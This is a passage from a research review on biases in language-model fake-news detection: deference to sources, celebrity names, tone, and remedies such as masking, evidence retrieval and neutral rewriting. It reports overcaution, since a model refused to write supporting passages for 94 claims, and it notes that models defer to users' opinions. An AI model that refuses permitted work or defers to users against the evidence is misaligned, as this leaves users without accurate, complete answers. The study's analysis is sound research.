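Kumar and Chopra then looked for separate causes inside the models. In Qwen3.5 27B, removing a direction associated with cited sources reduced deference to sources by 70 percentage points and deference to users by 17. Removing the direction associated with users reduced deference to sources by 11 points and deference to users by 42. Training a model to resist its users' opinions may therefore do little to stop it from deferring to a quoted source.

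It makes sense to trust a source that really is verified, but in these prompts the only evidence of verification was the note itself, and the models could already answer correctly without it. A fake news writer can easily add "a verified source confirmed" to any story. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether this would change a model's verdict on the story. Their results may not carry over, because the source would then be part of the text being judged and not a note from outside it.

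Models also discount weak sources. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured how much new information changes a model's estimate of how likely something is. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The new information moved the estimates in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of 15 test configurations, the estimates moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less when the information began with "Someone said that" than when it began with "Here is something else you learned".

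A careful reader would also discount hearsay, since it is weaker evidence than knowledge. We don't know how large the discount should be, because the dataset records only whether each sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. In several configurations, though, hearsay also made estimates move in the wrong direction more often, which is harder to defend. The sentences described everyday situations rather than news, but news reports consist largely of things that someone said.

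### The situation described in the prompt

A prompt can also influence a verdict without changing anyone in the story. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Same Claim, Different Judgment*, asked 22 models whether financial claims were true, with and without an added scenario, such as one involving a small private investor who tends to follow the crowd. The scenarios left the target, speaker and source unchanged, so any effect shows only that verdicts depend on irrelevant context.

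Liu and colleagues report that the scenarios with private investors and crowd-following had some of the strongest effects and usually worsened performance. They set the models' randomness to zero, which removes most of the sampling noise. However, the main test contained only 144 claims, 23 of them true, so one changed verdict on a true claim moves recall for "true" by 4.3 percentage points.

The imbalance also made the models look better than they were. All of them had an F1 score above 0.85 for false claims, which Liu and colleagues describe as reliable detection, but a model that called all 144 claims false would score 0.91. They measure bias as the difference between F1 with and without the scenario. As in the experiments on tone, this difference can be small even when many verdicts change.

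### Famous names and silent texts

The best recent evidence on how names activate a model's memory comes from a task other than judging veracity. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) chose 995 people with heavily viewed Wikipedia articles and wrote short texts about ordinary people with the same names. Each famous name had up to four control names, including an invented one and one that shared only the surname. In late October 2026, they asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna to label the person's occupation, age, country and gender. The models had to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise answer "cannot determine".

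Some texts contradicted what the models had learned, for instance by giving a celebrity's name to a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. No model ever chose the learned fact over the text, although the models recognised 93% to 99% of the famous names.

Other texts contained no relevant information and mentioned only something like joining a choir. When these texts used a famous person's name, GPT-5.6 Luna gave that person's real occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than when they used an invented name. The difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country. Noise can't explain these results, because the model's rate for invented names was zero. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered "cannot determine" on these three questions. Gender followed a different pattern, because many first names reveal it.

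Of the 359 unsupported labels that GPT-5.6 Luna gave to famous names, 354 were correct about the celebrity, so a check against an encyclopedia would have found almost nothing wrong. The effect on occupation was 30.7 points for people who had been in the public eye continuously, compared with 7.3 points for those whose page views had peaked in a single month. A reminder that people can share a name eliminated this effect, as did masking the names.

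The right answer in this annotation task depends only on the text, but a veracity judgement is about the world, so using facts from training is not a mistake in itself. If a model has learned from the city's accounts that the flood fund is untouched, it should use that fact to reject the story about Mayor Lang.

The audit still gives reason to expect that names influence veracity judgements, because most news articles, like the silent texts, lack the evidence needed to settle the question. The audit also let the models answer "cannot determine", whereas many fake news prompts allow only "real" or "fake". When Wang and Song promised a bonus for specific answers, the difference in occupation labels for GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 17.0 to 29.3 points. A prompt that forbids abstaining might have a similar effect, even on the two models that always abstained in the audit.

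The audit does not show that the memories amount to prejudice. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied facts, and nearly all of them were right. A new accusation against Lang is different because a model's memory can contain his reputation but no fact that settles the matter. The reassuring result on contradictory texts is also limited, because a model can assume that the plumber in Winnipeg merely shares a celebrity's name but can't dismiss a news report about the real mayor that way. A fact-checker should sometimes trust its memory over an article, so always deferring to the text would be a fault when judging veracity.

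In a test closer to reputation, Wang and Song asked the models to rate job applicants' suitability for leadership from notes that mentioned only hobbies. Giving an applicant a famous name raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's average rating by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale. GPT-5.6 Luna's average rose by 0.22 points, but the rise was not statistically significant in the data reserved for confirmation. Gemini 3.8 Flash had never filled in an occupation, age or country from memory, so a name can affect a model's evaluation even when the model passes a test of facts. The effect was small, though, and fame is not the same as a good or bad reputation.

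### The missing swap of targets

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test of the target-prior shortcut, which would swap one real politician or party for another in otherwise identical news items and compare the veracity judgements. AlDahoul and Zaki mention a code repository from October 2026 that swaps party labels on LIAR claims, but describe it as work on the speaker's party. *PolBiX* (Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues) changed politically loaded words in German claims without changing the facts. The German study of false premises compared parties but used different policy positions for each.

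The main obstacle is that a new name can make a true claim false, as Lang and Moss illustrate. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses such swaps to produce false statements, changing "Paris is the capital city of France" to "Athens is the capital city of France".

The closest existing experiment avoids this problem by changing the evidence along with the claim. For LiveFact, Xu and colleagues replaced names such as "Trump" with invented ones such as "Wannetta" in the claim, the background information and the search results. If the evidence supported the original claim, the altered evidence supports the altered claim, so the correct verdict stays the same. They measured the share of verdicts that changed, which they call the overturn rate. The models generated their most probable words, which minimises random changes in the verdicts.

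Xu and colleagues changed the names in claims to detect memorised answers. To check that the method worked, they trained Qwen3 30B on the test answers. Its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 99.9% on the original claims but reached only 84.8% on the renamed ones, so part of what it had memorised was evidently tied to the names.

If replacing Trump with Wannetta overturns a model's verdict in LiveFact, the cause is not necessarily prejudice. The replacement removes any attitude the model has towards Trump, but also the effect of what it learned about him and any memorised details of the story. Swapping two equally well-known politicians from rival parties would keep fame roughly constant, provided that the evidence was changed to match. But the altered evidence may contradict what the model learned in training about the real person, and this becomes more likely the more famous the politicians are.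 Using recent or invented local events would reduce this risk, because the model would not have been trained on accounts of what either politician had done.

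## Trials of instructions, name masking and supplied evidence

The simplest remedies change only the model's input. A developer can add a warning to the prompt, hide the names or supply evidence that should outweigh tone and reputation. Developers can use these methods even on commercial models whose parameters are secret. But few researchers have tried them against either shortcut in veracity judgements, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

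### Warnings and worked examples

Li and colleagues tried two warnings in stance detection. In one prompt, they told the models that a text's sentiment need not match its author's attitude, and that they should not base their answer on emotion alone. In another, they told the models to judge from the text alone and leave out their own attitude towards the target. They also tried a prompt with four worked examples, for which GPT-4 wrote step-by-step reasoning. The table shows Bias-SSC, the average lean across positive, neutral and negative texts.

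| Dataset | Model | Plain prompt | Warning about tone | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sem16 | GPT-3.5 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Sem16 | LLaMA-2-70b | 17.8 | 19.2 | 27.5 |
| P-Stance | GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 23.5 | 22.8 |
| P-Stance | LLaMA-2-70b | 23.4 | 24.9 | 22.8 |
| VAST | GPT-3.5 | 28.7 | 30.5 | 16.3 |
| VAST | LLaMA-2-70b | 16.9 | 19.6 | 22.6 |

The warning about tone made the lean worse in four of the six cases. Its best result was with GPT-3.5 on Sem16, but almost nine tenths of that improvement came from neutral tweets, which make up only 6% of the dataset. On positive tweets the lean rose slightly. Since even the best result came mainly from tweets with little emotion, the warning probably did not work as intended. The wording may be part of the problem, because telling a model not to use emotion as its *only* basis still allows it to use emotion alongside other evidence.

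The warning about attitudes did a little better. It lowered Bias-TPB, the corresponding measure for targets, in five of six cases, but only by about 1 point on average. But on P-Stance, both models' lean was strongest on tweets about Donald Trump, and it rose slightly with the warning.

Worked examples had much larger effects, in opposite directions. They raised GPT-3.5's F1 score on VAST from 49.9 to 69.9 and cut its lean by 12 points, perhaps because they made the task itself clearer. On Sem16, they increased LLaMA-2's lean by almost 10 points and slightly lowered its F1.

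Even these effects depend on how the question is phrased. Li and colleagues tested the worked examples in three differently worded prompts on Sem16. Across the three, GPT-3.5's lean ranged from 18.1 to 26.4 and LLaMA-2's from 19.5 to 27.5. When the prompt listed the answers as options A, B and C, both models were within 2 points of their plain-prompt scores, so the examples seemed to have little effect. Rewording the question made more difference than either warning, so a trial with a single wording is weak evidence of whether a warning works.

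### A reminder that worked

Wang and Song had far more success in October 2026 with a two-sentence instruction. They told the models that the person in the text might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure, and that only what the text said about this person counted. GPT-5.6 Luna then stopped filling in celebrities' occupations, ages and countries from memory.

The reminder's one drawback was that GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender fell from 85.9% to 77.7% in texts where pronouns showed a person's gender, partly because the model declined to answer more often. The reminder seems to have led the model to discount information that was actually in the text.

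The better result may be partly because the models were almost three years newer. The task may also have helped, because a model that ignores a remembered occupation can answer "cannot determine", while a model that ignores tone still has to identify the author's stance. Rerunning Li and colleagues' warnings on a 2026 model would help separate these explanations, but nobody appears to have done so.

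A third explanation, that the reminder was more specific, has the best evidence. The original prompt had already told GPT-5.6 Luna to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, but the model still relied on its memory. The reminder stopped this on the same texts. It gave the model a fact that made the memory irrelevant, whereas a model told to leave out its own attitude must first recognise that attitude.

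This is also why the reminder can't be carried over to news. A story about Mayor Lang really is about Mayor Lang, so telling the model otherwise would be false. An honest version would have to be a request to disregard his reputation, which is much closer to the warnings that barely worked.

### Steering the reasoning

A more elaborate approach acts on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering*, tested it on social stereotypes. In one example, a retiree and a high school student are talking about risky behaviour, and the model is asked which of them is a risk-taker. The correct answer is "can't answer", because the story doesn't contain that information. A model is in a similar position when a news article lacks the evidence to settle its own claim.

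The method, causal front-door prompting, starts from the idea that associations learned in training affect the answer but can't be observed. The written reasoning can be. If the question $Q$ affects the answer $A$ only through the reasoning $c$, its effect without the hidden associations is

$$P(A \mid do(Q)) = \sum_c P(c \mid Q) \sum_q P(A \mid c, q)\,P(q)$$

The first factor is how often the model reasons in a particular way about this question. The inner sum is how often that reasoning leads to answer $A$, averaged over many questions $q$.

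Yang and colleagues estimate both parts by asking the model repeatedly. They collect, say, ten lines of reasoning and sort them into three clusters. For each cluster, they show the model similar examples of stereotyped reasoning alongside corrected versions, then ask the question five more times. They then weight the new answers by cluster size.

In the example, six of the ten original answers named the student. The clusters contained 40%, 50% and 10% of the reasoning. After the model had seen the corrected examples, it answered "can't answer" 100%, 60% and 100% of the time, so the weighted share was

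$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.8$$

and the verdict changed to the correct one.

Yang and colleagues also tried a plain instruction to be fair and avoid stereotypes. The table shows their accuracy figures averaged over the 11 categories of BBQ, a benchmark of such questions.

| Model | Plain prompt | Fairness instruction | Front-door prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 82.6% | 89.3% | 95.7% |
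| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2% | 87.1% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8% | 90.2% | 96.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.8% |

The plain instruction helped every model on average, but not reliably. On questions about age, it raised LLaMA-3's accuracy from 66.5% to 87.0%, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 65.5% to 64.0% and made its answers more stereotyped. Front-door prompting brought both models to at least 99% on those questions. It did worse than a plain prompt in a few cases. For example, Qwen-3's accuracy on questions about sexual orientation fell from 91.9% to 88.8%.

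The comparison is biased towards front-door prompting, because only that prompt included solved examples from the same benchmark. Some of the gain may come from the examples alone. The causal argument is also doubtful, because it requires that the hidden associations do not shape the reasoning directly, yet Yang and colleagues print one line of reasoning that openly relies on a racist stereotype about crime. It is safer to regard the method as a careful voting scheme that needs at least 25 responses per question.

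To use the method on news, someone would have to write pairs of flawed and corrected reasoning about tone and reputation. These would be harder to write than the pairs for BBQ, because a speaker's record sometimes justifies an answer, while a stereotype in BBQ never does.

### Hiding the names

Name masking replaces each name with a placeholder such as "[PERSON]" before the model reads the text, so that the name cannot trigger the shortcut. In Wang and Song's audit, this eliminated GPT-5.6 Luna's memory shortcuts as completely as the reminder had. It also improved the gender labels, because the models now relied on pronouns, and all three reached 100% accuracy. The method requires software that finds every name, and it is unsuitable for studies of who the people are.

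Wang and Song also compared each model's masked and unmasked answers. The two differed on 12.5% of items for GPT-5.6 Luna, 6.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 1.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Where the text did support an answer, the two differed at most 1.0% of the time, which is the comparison's false alarm rate. Using the masked answer whenever the two differed raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%, but required asking every question twice.

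These results may not carry over to veracity judgements, where masking can delete the very fact to be checked. The neutral version of the flood fund story becomes:

> [PERSON 1] said on Tuesday that [PERSON 2] spent two million dollars of the flood fund on a new office.

If Lang spent the money and Moss did not, masking turns a true story and a false one into this same text. A detector that gives the text a single verdict must be wrong about one of them. It can't check the accounts either, because the masked text doesn't identify the city. It can judge only by how plausible such stories are in general and how this one is written, so masking might even make a model rely more on tone.

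A difference between masked and unmasked verdicts is also harder to interpret for news, because the name may have triggered a prejudice or drawn on relevant knowledge, such as the fact that Lang's accounts are public and in order. Such differences could help an editor choose which items to check by hand, but automatically preferring the masked verdict would discard correct knowledge.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, tried to hide which person or thing a text names while keeping what kind it is. In one example, GPT-3.5 was given the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked whether Gates was a founder or a visitor in this context. It answered "founder". They then replaced his name with a placeholder, had the model list similar people, and stated in the prompt that the placeholder could be any of Bill Gates, Jeff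 Bezos and Steve Jobs. After they did the same for Microsoft, GPT-3.5 answered "visitor". In reading comprehension, the method raised the share of exactly correct answers by up to 20.5 percentage points over the best alternative.

The study also compared ways of hiding names while training two small models, RoBERTa and SpanBERT. For these models, the compromise was to replace the internal representation of a name with a blend of the representations of similar names. The altered tests, such as reading comprehension passages with substituted answers, were harder for models that relied on remembered names.

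| Treatment of names | Relation between names, ordinary test (F1) | Same, altered test | Reading comprehension, ordinary test (exact match) | Same, altered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71.1 | 62.3 | 79.1 | 63.1 |
| Placeholder | 61.4 | 61.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| Random name of the same type | 66.6 | 65.8 | 76.4 | 70.8 |
| Blend of similar names | 70.8 | 68.0 | 77.0 | 72.2 |

Placeholders lowered the score on the ordinary test of relations by almost 10 points and didn't raise it on the altered one. The blend kept nearly all of the ordinary performance and did best on both altered tests. But it wouldn't fix the problem in the flood fund story, because telling a model that the accused could be Lang, Moss or some other mayor tells it that he is a mayor but not which one.

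Rewriting an article neutrally before the model judges it hides the original tone, much as masking hides names. Llama's lower score on neutral GossipCop articles in the experiment by Tahmasebi and colleagues suggests that rewriting can remove useful information too.

### Supplying evidence

An article rarely settles its own truth, but a model that has the city's accounts in front of it shouldn't need Lang's reputation.

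*ZoFia* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) depends on names to find evidence. It picks out the most important people, places and organisations in an article, searches the web for pages that mention all of them, and adds the opening sentences of their Wikipedia entries. Several copies of a language model then examine the wording, the logic and the individual claims. Another copy argues that the article is real, one argues that it is fake, and a third acts as judge. The search covers only pages published before the article and excludes fact-checking sites, to avoid giving the model the answer.

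With DeepSeek-v3, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 91.5% on PolitiFact and from 61.0% to 79.0% on GossipCop. (The F1 scores reported for the plain models are less reliable, because most are too low to be a two-label macro-F1 at the stated accuracy.) The system reached 71.4% on GossipCop without any search, so about 10 of the 18 points gained there came from the division of labour and the debate rather than from retrieval. The articles are also old enough that DeepSeek-v3 may have memorised some of them in training, which a date limit on the search can't prevent.

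ZoFia can be more accurate and still rely on tone or reputation. Its use of tone is deliberate, because one copy of the model is assigned to look for emotional and inflammatory language as a sign of fake news. Removing that copy lowered accuracy on GossipCop by about 1 point. The Wikipedia summaries might also bring a target's reputation into the judgement. Nobody has reported how often ZoFia's verdict changes when an article's tone does.

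### When evidence and belief disagree

Evidence can only displace a prior if the model gives it enough weight. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, using claims from fact-checking datasets. They asked seven models about each claim repeatedly without evidence, and counted a model as confident if its verdict never varied. They then supplied correct evidence where the model had been wrong and false evidence where it had been right. GPT-4o had made the false evidence by swapping names in the original or reversing its meaning.

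| Model | Confident and right: kept verdict despite false evidence | Confident and wrong: corrected by true evidence | Uncertain and wrong: corrected by true evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 71.7% | 40.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 43.7% | 60.0% |
| Phi-4 | 49.4% | 42.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 50.6% | 29.8% | 47.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.6% | 26.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 24.7% | 57.6% |
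| Llama 3 8B | 30.0% | 30.8% | 40.2% |

True evidence corrected fewer than half of the confident errors in every model. This matters a great deal for GPT-4o-mini, which was confidently wrong about 34% of the claims and uncertain and wrong about only 3%. If a model confidently judges Lang to be corrupt, showing it the city's accounts may not change that judgement. But this experiment tested verdicts on particular claims, and a vague bias against a politician might be easier to correct.

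GPT-4o-mini abandoned 60% of its confident correct verdicts when given false evidence, but only 25% of its confident errors when given true evidence. The claims it gets wrong are probably harder, and the genuine evidence about them is probably less clear-cut than text that GPT-4o wrote to contradict a verdict, so the gap may not reflect a preference for false evidence.

Sun and colleagues also tested claims about events that happened after the models' training. Given evidence, Llama 3 8B corrected 97% of its errors on these claims. But the claims were all true, so a model that accepted any claim accompanied by evidence would have scored 100%. False evidence also misled Llama 3 8B more than any other model, so a likely explanation for its high score is that it tends to accept whatever evidence it is given.

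Larger models may handle the conflict better. Within the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter version had by far the best balance between accepting true evidence and resisting false evidence. For existing models, Sun and colleagues propose sampling several verdicts with the evidence and several without it, and using those made without it only if they are clearly more consistent. With five samples of each, accuracy was between 57% and 63% when half of the evidence was false, and no model exceeded 70% even when all of it was true.

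### Priors in the search itself

A model's bias can also affect which evidence it finds. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a system in which Llama 3.1 8B writes imaginary fact-checks of a claim and then searches for real text that resembles them. If the model is biased towards treating Lang as guilty, it may write fact-checks that describe him as guilty and find articles that support that view.

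To test this, they told the model to write passages that supported, refuted or gave a balanced view of each of 500 claims. Documents found in both of two conditions made up 42% to 56% of all the documents found in either. Bakke and Heggelund describe about half of the documents as unique to each condition. That is somewhat too high, because if two sets are equally large, an overlap of 42% means that only 41% of each set is unique.

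The verdicts seemed to change much less. With supporting passages, the share of claims judged "supported" rose from 28.4% to 32.4%, and no label's share moved by more than 4 points in any condition. Bakke and Heggelund conclude that the final step is robust to differences in the evidence. But totals can stay stable while many individual verdicts change, as happened in the experiments on tone, and the study gives no flip rate. For one false claim about the politician Matt Gaetz, the ordinary system and the three altered ones produced three different verdicts between them.

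When the model had to write supporting passages, it refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims, including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. In every other condition, it refused for no more than five claims. Safety training may therefore have the unintended effect of making it easier to find evidence against a controversial claim than for it. This does little harm when the claim is absurd, but the model could also refuse to support a true accusation against a well-known person.

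When there is no evidence yet, the best remedy may be to let the model withhold a definite verdict. In December's results for LiveFact, Xu and colleagues gave models only evidence from at least three days before the event. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right 43.5% of the time when it had to choose a verdict, and 82.8% when it could answer "ambiguous". The two figures are based on different correct answers, and across the whole benchmark a model that always answered "ambiguous" at this stage would score about 84%. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 22.6% even with the "ambiguous" option, because it kept giving definite verdicts.

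Evidence and masking might work better together than separately. Masking alone makes a claim impossible to check, and a search needs the names. A system could search with the real names first, then replace them consistently in both the claim and the evidence before asking for a verdict. The city's accounts would still show whether "[PERSON 2]" spent the money, but the model could not rely on the person's reputation. LiveFact's renamed claims and evidence show that this is feasible, although Xu and colleagues leave the names of news outlets in place. Replacing names may not be enough to hide famous targets, since a model could probably recognise a president from the events alone.

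## Trials of training on rewritten news

Instructions, masking and evidence leave the model unchanged, but training can change how strongly a detector responds to tone. Researchers have used rewritten articles for this in two ways. The first adds the rewrites to the training data. If the flood fund story is false, the detector also learns from angry and neutral versions of it, all labelled "fake", so tone becomes less useful for predicting the label. The second converts every article to a neutral version before training and before each verdict, so the detector never reads the original tone.

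Adding variants encourages a detector to ignore tone but can't guarantee that it will. Conversion would guarantee it if the rewriting worked perfectly. Let $g$ be the rewriting, $f$ the detector and $X(z)$ the version of an article with tone $z$. Then

$$g(X(z)) = g(X(z')) \;\Rightarrow\; f(g(X(z))) = f(g(X(z')))$$

If a language model rewrites the angry and cheerful versions of a story into the same neutral text, the detector must give both the same verdict, whatever it has learned. But the model will not produce exactly the same text from both, so some of the tone may remain.

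### Adding rewritten copies

SheepDog, the detector by Wu and colleagues, trains on two GPT-3.5 rewrites alongside each original article. One rewrite imitates a reliable outlet ("neutral" or "objective and professional") and the other an unreliable outlet ("sensational" or "emotionally triggering"). RoBERTa learned three tasks at once: to label the original article correctly, to give both rewrites the same verdict as the original, and to predict which faults GPT-3.5 had found in a fake article, such as a lack of credible sources.

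For the second task, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If $p$ is the probability of a label for the original article and $q$ its probability for a rewrite, the divergence is

$$D = \sum_{\text{labels}} p \,\ln\frac{p}{q}$$

Suppose the detector gives the original flood fund story a 0.62 probability of being fake. If the sensational version also gets 0.62, $D$ is zero. If it gets 0.90, $D$ is 0.28, and training adjusts the detector to bring the two probabilities closer together.

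Wu and colleagues tested SheepDog by having GPT-3.5 rewrite real test articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and fake ones in the style of CNN. They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The scores are macro-F1.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on originals only | 76.2 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| SheepDog without rewrites | 76.7 | 71.0 | 53.3 |
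| SheepDog without fault labels | 80.7 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| Full SheepDog | 81.0 | 74.5 | 85.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the rewrites, which did not reduce accuracy on unaltered articles. On those articles, SheepDog scored about 1 or 2 points higher than RoBERTa on PolitiFact and GossipCop, and 93.0 compared with 82.1 on LUN. Wu and colleagues attribute the large gain on LUN to its training and test articles coming from different outlets. But they also say they split LUN at random, which would normally put the same outlets in both sets.

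On LUN, SheepDog's score depended heavily on the wording of the rewriting prompt. It scored about 86 when the unreliable version was always "sensational", but about 77 when it was always "emotionally triggering". The *National Enquirer* style is probably closer to "sensational". Training on variants may therefore protect a detector mainly against styles that resemble those variants. This could explain why SheepDog lost 17 points of accuracy on happy versions of PolitiFact articles in Guo and colleagues' tests, since none of its training prompts asked for a cheerful tone.

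### Converting every article to neutral text

Tahmasebi and colleagues followed their experiments on tone with a detector called AdSent, which works in four steps.

1. A language model rewrites every training article neutrally, with the same prompt as in the experiments on tone.
2. Llama 3.1 8B reads the neutral version and gives probabilities for the two answer words, "fake" and "real", as in the zero-shot test.
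3. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\ln p(\text{correct label})$. For a fake article, the loss is 0.48 if the model gives "fake" a probability of 0.62, and 0.11 if it gives 0.90. The model goes through the training articles five times.
4. When a new article arrives, the language model first rewrites it neutrally, and the trained Llama judges the rewritten version.

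The main test used neutral versions of the PolitiFact and GossipCop test articles. For zero-shot Llama on PolitiFact, RStd is half the difference between 88.9 and 35.6, or 26.7.

| Test set | Detector | Real called real | Fake called fake | RStd | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 88.9% | 35.6% | 26.7 | 59.3 |
| PolitiFact | Qwen2.5 7B, zero-shot | 95.6% | 22.2% | 36.7 | 52.5 |
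| PolitiFact | SheepDog | 68.9% | 97.8% | 14.4 | 83.0 |
| PolitiFact | AdSent | 91.1% | 84.4% | 3.3 | 87.8 |
| GossipCop | Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 79.5% | 25.4% | 27.1 | 48.7 |
| GossipCop | Qwen2.5 7B, zero-shot | 99.1% | 3.7% | 47.7 | 37.1 |
| GossipCop | DeBERTa | 55.3% | 86.9% | 15.8 | 70.4 |
| GossipCop | SheepDog | 7.3% | 96.5% | 44.6 | 39.6 |
| GossipCop | AdSent | 88.6% | 72.3% | 8.1 | 78.3 |

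AdSent had the highest F1 score and the smallest lean on both datasets. (The table omits DeBERTa's results on PolitiFact because they are impossible: a precision of 100% for both labels would mean no errors, yet its accuracy was 70%. AdSent's GossipCop results are also slightly inconsistent, since its recalls imply an accuracy of 80.4% and the reported figure is 79.4%.)

Tahmasebi and colleagues also tested AdSent on the restyled PolitiFact articles from the SheepDog study. Each of the four sets combines one tabloid style for real news (the *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*) with one mainstream style for fake news (CNN or *The New York Times*). AdSent scored between 84.4 and 87.7, and SheepDog between 79.9 and 82.4. AdSent led by 4 or 5 points on every set, even though SheepDog had been trained to handle changes of style. Both scored 89.9 on unaltered articles.

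Style still affected AdSent's verdicts. It called 58% of articles fake in the set with *National Enquirer* and CNN styles, compared with 47% of the neutral versions. It correctly identified fewer of the real articles (77.8%) and more of the fake ones (93.3%). The neutral rewriting in step 4 should have removed most of this difference, if the experimenters applied it in this test.

In the last test, AdSent and SheepDog were trained on PolitiFact and evaluated on LUN. AdSent scored 75.1 on original articles and 70.3 on neutral versions, while SheepDog scored 66.3 and 59.7. With 1,500 test articles, AdSent's lead is too large to be due to chance. Both models still scored well below the 93.0 that SheepDog had reached when trained on LUN itself.

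### How much of the gain comes from neutral text

These results show that AdSent is a better detector than the alternatives in the study, but not that neutral rewriting is the reason. Unlike zero-shot Llama, AdSent was trained on the task and uses neutral text, and its model is much larger than SheepDog's. The study doesn't compare AdSent with the same Llama model trained on the unaltered articles. If that model did equally well, the neutral rewriting would have contributed nothing.

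The drop in RStd from 26.7 to 3.3 has the same problem. Half of the training articles were fake, so training alone could teach a model to stop calling most articles real. SheepDog's RStd on the original PolitiFact articles was only 1.8 without conversion to neutral text. A detector may simply be well balanced when the test articles resemble its training articles.

The main test also favoured AdSent because it was trained on neutral articles, like those in the test, while SheepDog and DeBERTa were trained on other kinds of text. Tahmasebi and colleagues chose neutral versions for this test because zero-shot Llama had its lowest F1 score on them. But emotional versions had changed more of Llama's verdicts, and the study gives no results for AdSent on those. Comparing AdSent's verdicts on positive, negative and neutral versions of the same articles would test most directly whether it ignores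 tone.

Wu and colleagues came closer to the missing comparison, using LLaMA-2 13B, an older model. They trained one copy on original articles and another on the originals plus two rewrites of each. The test again used the *National Enquirer* and CNN styles, and the scores are macro-F1.

| LLaMA-2 13B | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 33.2 | 25.8 | 32.6 |
| Trained on originals | 37.0 | 47.8 | 34.3 |
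| Trained on originals and rewrites | 44.4 | 56.1 | 42.2 |

The rewrites added 7 or 8 points on each dataset, so they seem to help a larger model too. But on GossipCop, ordinary training produced 22 of the 30 points gained. The copy with rewrites also had three times as much training text. Since each copy went through its text once, this meant about 68 parameter updates on PolitiFact instead of 23, so part of the gain may come from longer training. Even the best copy did worse than random guessing on PolitiFact and LUN.

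AdSent's lead over SheepDog on PolitiFact is also small. Of the 90 neutral articles, each worth 1.1 points, AdSent judged 79 correctly and SheepDog judged 75, a difference that could easily be chance.

On GossipCop, AdSent leads SheepDog by 39 points, mostly because SheepDog recognised only 7% of real articles. This runs against the idea that neutral news looks real to detectors. DeBERTa also tended to label these articles fake, though less strongly. Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest that SheepDog's robustness to style does not fully extend to tone. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because SheepDog's accuracy stayed near 75% when Guo and colleagues tested it on emotional versions of GossipCop articles. The cause seems more likely to be something specific to these neutral rewrites, such as the phrasing of the model that wrote them. DeBERTa is therefore the better comparison on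 GossipCop, and AdSent beat it by 8 points.

AdSent's results also suggest that neutral rewriting reduces performance. AdSent rewrites every article neutrally before judging it, so original and neutral test articles should get nearly the same scores. Yet its F1 was 2 points lower on the neutral PolitiFact articles and 5 points lower on the neutral LUN articles. The experimenters may have skipped the rewriting step for the originals, or the neutral articles may have been rewritten twice. In either case, the neutral articles went through one more rewrite than the originals.

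### A harder test of neutral rewriting

Wan and colleagues tested conversion under much harsher conditions by reversing the link between a feature and the label. Their shortcut mitigation framework (SMF) rewrites every text before the model trains on it or classifies it. They compared three kinds of rewriting: a paraphrase, a summary meant to keep only what bears on truth, and a version that replaces the suspect feature with a neutral one. The table gives DeBERTa's average accuracy on 16 datasets when the reversed feature was tone, word difficulty, or the gender of an imagined author.

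| Rewriting | Tone | Word choice | Author's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 6.4% | 74.0% |
| Paraphrase | 22.7% | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| Neutral version | 44.0% | 41.5% | 72.8% |
| Summary | 45.4% | 33.6% | 69.8% |

Neutral rewriting more than doubled accuracy when tone was reversed, but accuracy was still below 50%. If the rewriting had removed tone completely, accuracy should have returned to near the 80% that DeBERTa reached without the reversal. Traces of the original tone must have survived, and DeBERTa learned to use them. Tone predicts the label much less reliably in ordinary news, so using such traces would improve a detector's accuracy less.

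Combining methods removed more of the shortcut. On AntiVax, a dataset of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, DeBERTa's accuracy on tweets with reversed tone was 44.8% when trained with neutral versions alone and 69.2% when trained with both neutral versions and summaries.

The largest improvement Wan and colleagues report, 838.4%, is relative to a low starting accuracy. The detector's accuracy rose from 6.8% to 63.9%, still well below the 78.4% it had reached without the reversed feature.

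The author's gender was almost useless as a shortcut in these texts, so the gender column shows how rewriting affects accuracy when there is little to remove. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points. It fell most with summaries, which had worked best against the tone shortcut. Wan and colleagues think that rewriting may slightly change whether a text is true. Loss of detail is another plausible cause.

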